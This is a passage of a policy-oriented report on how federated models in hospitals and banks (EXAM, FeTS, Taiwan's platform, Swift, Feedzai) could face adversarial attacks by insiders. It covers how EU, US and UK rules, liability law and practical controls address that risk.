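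The server sent each training site a new global model in every round. Pati and colleagues stopped after 73 rounds because they had seen no meaningful change since round 42. A site that left at round 42 would therefore have kept a copy almost as useful to an attacker as the final model. This made little difference because the team later released the final models publicly. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, a recent review, still describes the role of FeTS in clinical trials as a prospect, saying that its federated approach "may become essential" for trials at several centres.

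Both teams concentrated on privacy and the security of training. Dayan and colleagues found that EXAM performed about as well when sites shared only 25% of their parameter updates, which gives an eavesdropper less information. Pati and colleagues listed data extraction, model theft and poisoned updates as threats. They relied on encrypted connections, protected hardware at the server and a network of sites that trusted one another. Neither team reported results from a test with adversarial inputs.

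Taiwan's health ministry launched a national federated learning platform in January 2026. 聯合新聞網's *衛福部啟動跨國聯邦學習平台 強化智慧醫療效能*, a Taiwanese news report, describes four lead hospitals that connect 16 hospitals to a ministry server. One of the four, Tri-Service General Hospital, had also helped train EXAM. The ministry wants to extend the platform to every hospital in Taiwan, and has arranged with Mahidol University in Thailand to validate each country's models in the other. The platform is meant to support many models, so the possible insiders could differ from one model to the next.

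### Bank federations

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, announced two separate anti-fraud projects in May 2024 (Swift, 2024). One would improve its existing Payment Controls service with customers' live data, and the other would test federated learning with ten institutions, including Deutsche Bank and HSBC. Only the Payment Controls project used real payments, so the results on real payments are not evidence about federated learning.

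By December 2024 the federated trial included 12 institutions. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) explains that each bank would train a copy of Swift's anomaly detector, and Swift would then return the improved model for the banks to use on their own payments. Every bank would therefore have white-box access to the model. The design also included secure aggregation, which would make malicious updates harder to screen out.

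Swift (2025) reported that 13 institutions took part and that the shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained at one institution. The trial used ten million artificial transactions in a test environment, so it did not test the model against fraudsters who change tactics after a transaction is refused. The announcement gives neither the detection rates nor the number of false alarms. Swift said it would recruit more banks before a second phase with real transactions, but it does not appear to have announced that this phase has begun.

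Feedzai (2026), the company where most of Melo's team worked, sells banks a fraud score that it says draws on federated learning across its customers. A bank submits a payment's details and receives a score rather than the model, so a dishonest employee there would have to attack by sending queries. Feedzai describes the system as sharing "aggregated risk signals", which may differ from the parameter averaging used in FedAvg.

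| Project | Participants | Task | Status | Who receives the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 20 institutions | Predict oxygen needs | Research | All sites, then the public |
| FeTS | 71 sites, 49 of them training | Outline brain tumours | Research | Training sites, then the public |
| Taiwan's platform | 4 lead hospitals connecting 16 | Train and validate medical models | Launched January 2026 | Hospitals training each model |
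| Swift | 13 institutions | Find anomalous payments | Trial on artificial data | Participating banks, under the 2024 design |
| Feedzai IQ Score | Customer banks | Score payments for fraud | On sale | Banks receive scores |

Swift's announcements and the report on Taiwan's launch do not mention tests with adversarial inputs either.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so developers must choose and justify their own.

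Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its purpose, and federated training makes no difference. Models that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, but the Act expressly exempts those used to detect financial fraud. If a group of banks trained one model of each kind on much the same customers' data, only the creditworthiness model would have to meet Article 15.

Medical software usually becomes high-risk through product law. It qualifies if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and these might include a model like EXAM.

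The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product law. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption would cover projects like EXAM and FeTS until their models enter clinical service.

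### Device regulators, bank supervisors and NIST

In the United States, the law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers model likely threats and run penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion, data poisoning and model theft as threats. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a reviewer can ask why an applicant did not follow it.

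Banks are also responsible for models that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance that called for independent experts to challenge each model, including models bought from outside. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority followed with similar principles, which since May 2024 have applied to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. A bank in a federation could not rely on the server's checks alone, because its own validators would have to understand the model's limits.

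The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks since January 2025 and covers the computer systems around a fraud model. It requires selected institutions to undergo simulated attacks at least every three years, and allows several institutions to share a test of a common supplier. A shared test would be a natural place to try adversarial payments, though the Act does not specifically require this.

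The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy of attacks on AI in March 2025. It separates evasion from poisoning and privacy attacks, and classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy is voluntary and does not certify anything. A consortium would mainly use it to make contracts and test reports more precise. For example, a contract could require resistance to white-box evasion by a member instead of resistance to "adversarial attacks", which could mean screening poisoned updates.

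### Who is responsible in a consortium

Under the AI Act, most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. This division works well when a company sells a finished product to a hospital, but it is harder to apply to a federation, where 20 hospitals may have developed the model together while a university ran the server and a company wrote the software.

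A consortium can settle which party is the provider by creating a legal entity that supplies the model under its own name. This becomes less clear if members personalise their copies, because a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become a provider itself and would then have to show that its version resists attack. Personalisation may protect the hospital from attacks by other members, but it could also increase the number of models that need testing.

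EU device law exempts some devices that hospitals make for their own use from the usual approval process, but only if the hospital does not transfer them to another legal entity. Sending a model to partner hospitals could break that condition.

Nobody may pool the members' data, so a consortium has to test its model without a central dataset. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a challenge, built on the FeTS project, that evaluated models across many sites. The challenge measured robustness by how well a model worked on scans from different institutions, but a consortium could test adversarial inputs the same way. A tester would send attack software to each hospital, which would run it locally and return only the results.

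Each hospital's results should stay separate. If three hospitals test 1,000, 500 and 100 altered scans, and the model classifies 900, 450 and 20 correctly, the combined robust accuracy is 86%, which hides the 20% accuracy at the third hospital. Small test sets also support weaker conclusions. If an attack fails on all 300 scans tested, the hospital can be 95% confident that the attack's true success rate is below 1%. With only 46 scans, that limit rises to about 6%.

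Pati and colleagues partly got around the ban on pooling by gathering, for testing, 332 of the 590 cases held at sites that did not train the model. One site with 46 cases had drawn some tumour outlines wrongly, and the team discovered this only after training, when they examined the site's low validation scores. An adversarial weakness would be harder to find this way, because validation scores on ordinary scans can remain high.

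If an employee at hospital A uses the global model to alter a scan, and hospital B misdiagnoses a patient as a result, the employee is responsible for the attack. But they may not be identifiable from the altered scan, because under FedAvg every member has the same model.

The patient may instead have a claim against the model's manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. If a defect and a third party both contributed to the injury, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer could then try to recover the money from hospital A. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, and there is no agreed level of robustness to judge it by.

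The directive covers injuries and damaged property, but not a bank's purely financial losses. Under EU payment law, the customer's bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, whichever model failed to detect it. Whether that bank can recover the loss from a partner would depend mainly on their contract.

### Controls and what they stop

A consortium contract can state who may copy the model, require members to log access and report leaks, and let partners audit those logs. Identity checks keep strangers from joining. The FeTS sites authenticated one another through personal communication, which would be difficult to maintain on a national platform. These measures don't prevent an authorised employee from running PGD on the model, but access logs could narrow the list of suspects.

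Digital signatures can protect a scan on its way from the scanner to the model. The scanner signs the file with a secret key, and the hospital checks the signature before passing the scan to the model. This would expose tampering by a device like the one that Mirsky and colleagues hid in a hospital network. The hospital must check the signature before any preprocessing, because preprocessing can change the file. The FeTS software, for example, aligns each scan to a standard brain and removes the skull. Like the hashes that Finlayson and colleagues proposed, a signature cannot expose manipulation that took place before the scanner created the file.

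Query limits hinder outsiders who search by trial and error, but not members who have the model's parameters. Keeping the finished model on a central server would help only partly, because members have already received nearly finished copies during training.

Joint red-team tests, in which specialists attack the model on the members' behalf, can find weaknesses before criminals do. The tests should include white-box attacks using the exact model that members receive, and attacks designed to evade any detector. The attack software is sensitive because a dishonest member could keep it.

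Human review works best when the reviewer can check the model's output against the input. A surgeon can compare a tumour outline with the scan, and a loan officer can ask for a payslip. EXAM's predictions are harder to check because a doctor cannot see on an X-ray whether the patient will need a ventilator in three days.

Hospitals can at least compare such predictions with what happened. This would reveal a sudden run of errors but probably not a single attack. At the largest independent test site, EXAM missed 7.1% of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within 72 hours, so one more miss would look like an ordinary mistake. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) warns that federated training can make accuracy uneven, which is a reason to monitor each hospital separately.

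If monitoring reveals an attack, the consortium needs the authority to withdraw the model everywhere and a fallback that staff know how to use. Each member must confirm that it has stopped using its copy, because the server cannot delete files from a hospital's computers. Copies that the public has downloaded cannot be recalled. Retraining from a new random start may not remove the weakness, since Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred almost perfectly between separately trained federated models. The members should therefore test a replacement before using it, both with the altered inputs that fooled the old model and with new attacks made on the replacement.
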